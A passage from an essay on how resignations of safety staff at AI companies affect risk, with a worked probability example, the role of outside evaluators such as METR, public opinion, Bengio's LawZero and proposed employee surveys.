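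What people do after leaving also matters. In the example with ten companies, suppose departures raise each company's chance of wrongly judging a system safe from 10% to 12%. The chance that at least one company runs it then rises from 65% to 72%. But if the people who left set up outside checks that catch half of these mistakes, that chance falls to 46%. Benton was about to join METR, which does work of this kind. Outside checks help only if companies allow them and act on the results.

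People who resign can also change public opinion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, and that AI company chiefs who called for a slowdown added to it. Coxon might not have had that effect by raising the same concerns inside Anthropic. But later resignations may attract less attention, and each removes someone who might have objected to a dangerous decision.

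Bengio has a stake in the question because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter invites people to join such efforts. He writes that he has never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control. He knows LawZero better than almost anyone, but he also chose to found it, and founders tend to overrate their own ventures. Someone deciding whether to leave an AI company should therefore be as cautious about his estimate of LawZero's prospects as about the company's estimate of its own safety.

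No public dataset tracks people's beliefs as they join, work at and leave AI companies, so nobody can yet say how much any of these filters matters. The companies could collect this data by asking applicants, including those who turn down a job, to estimate the risk, and by asking employees again every year and when they resign. An independent group would need to keep the answers confidential, because applicants might otherwise give the estimate they thought would get them hired.
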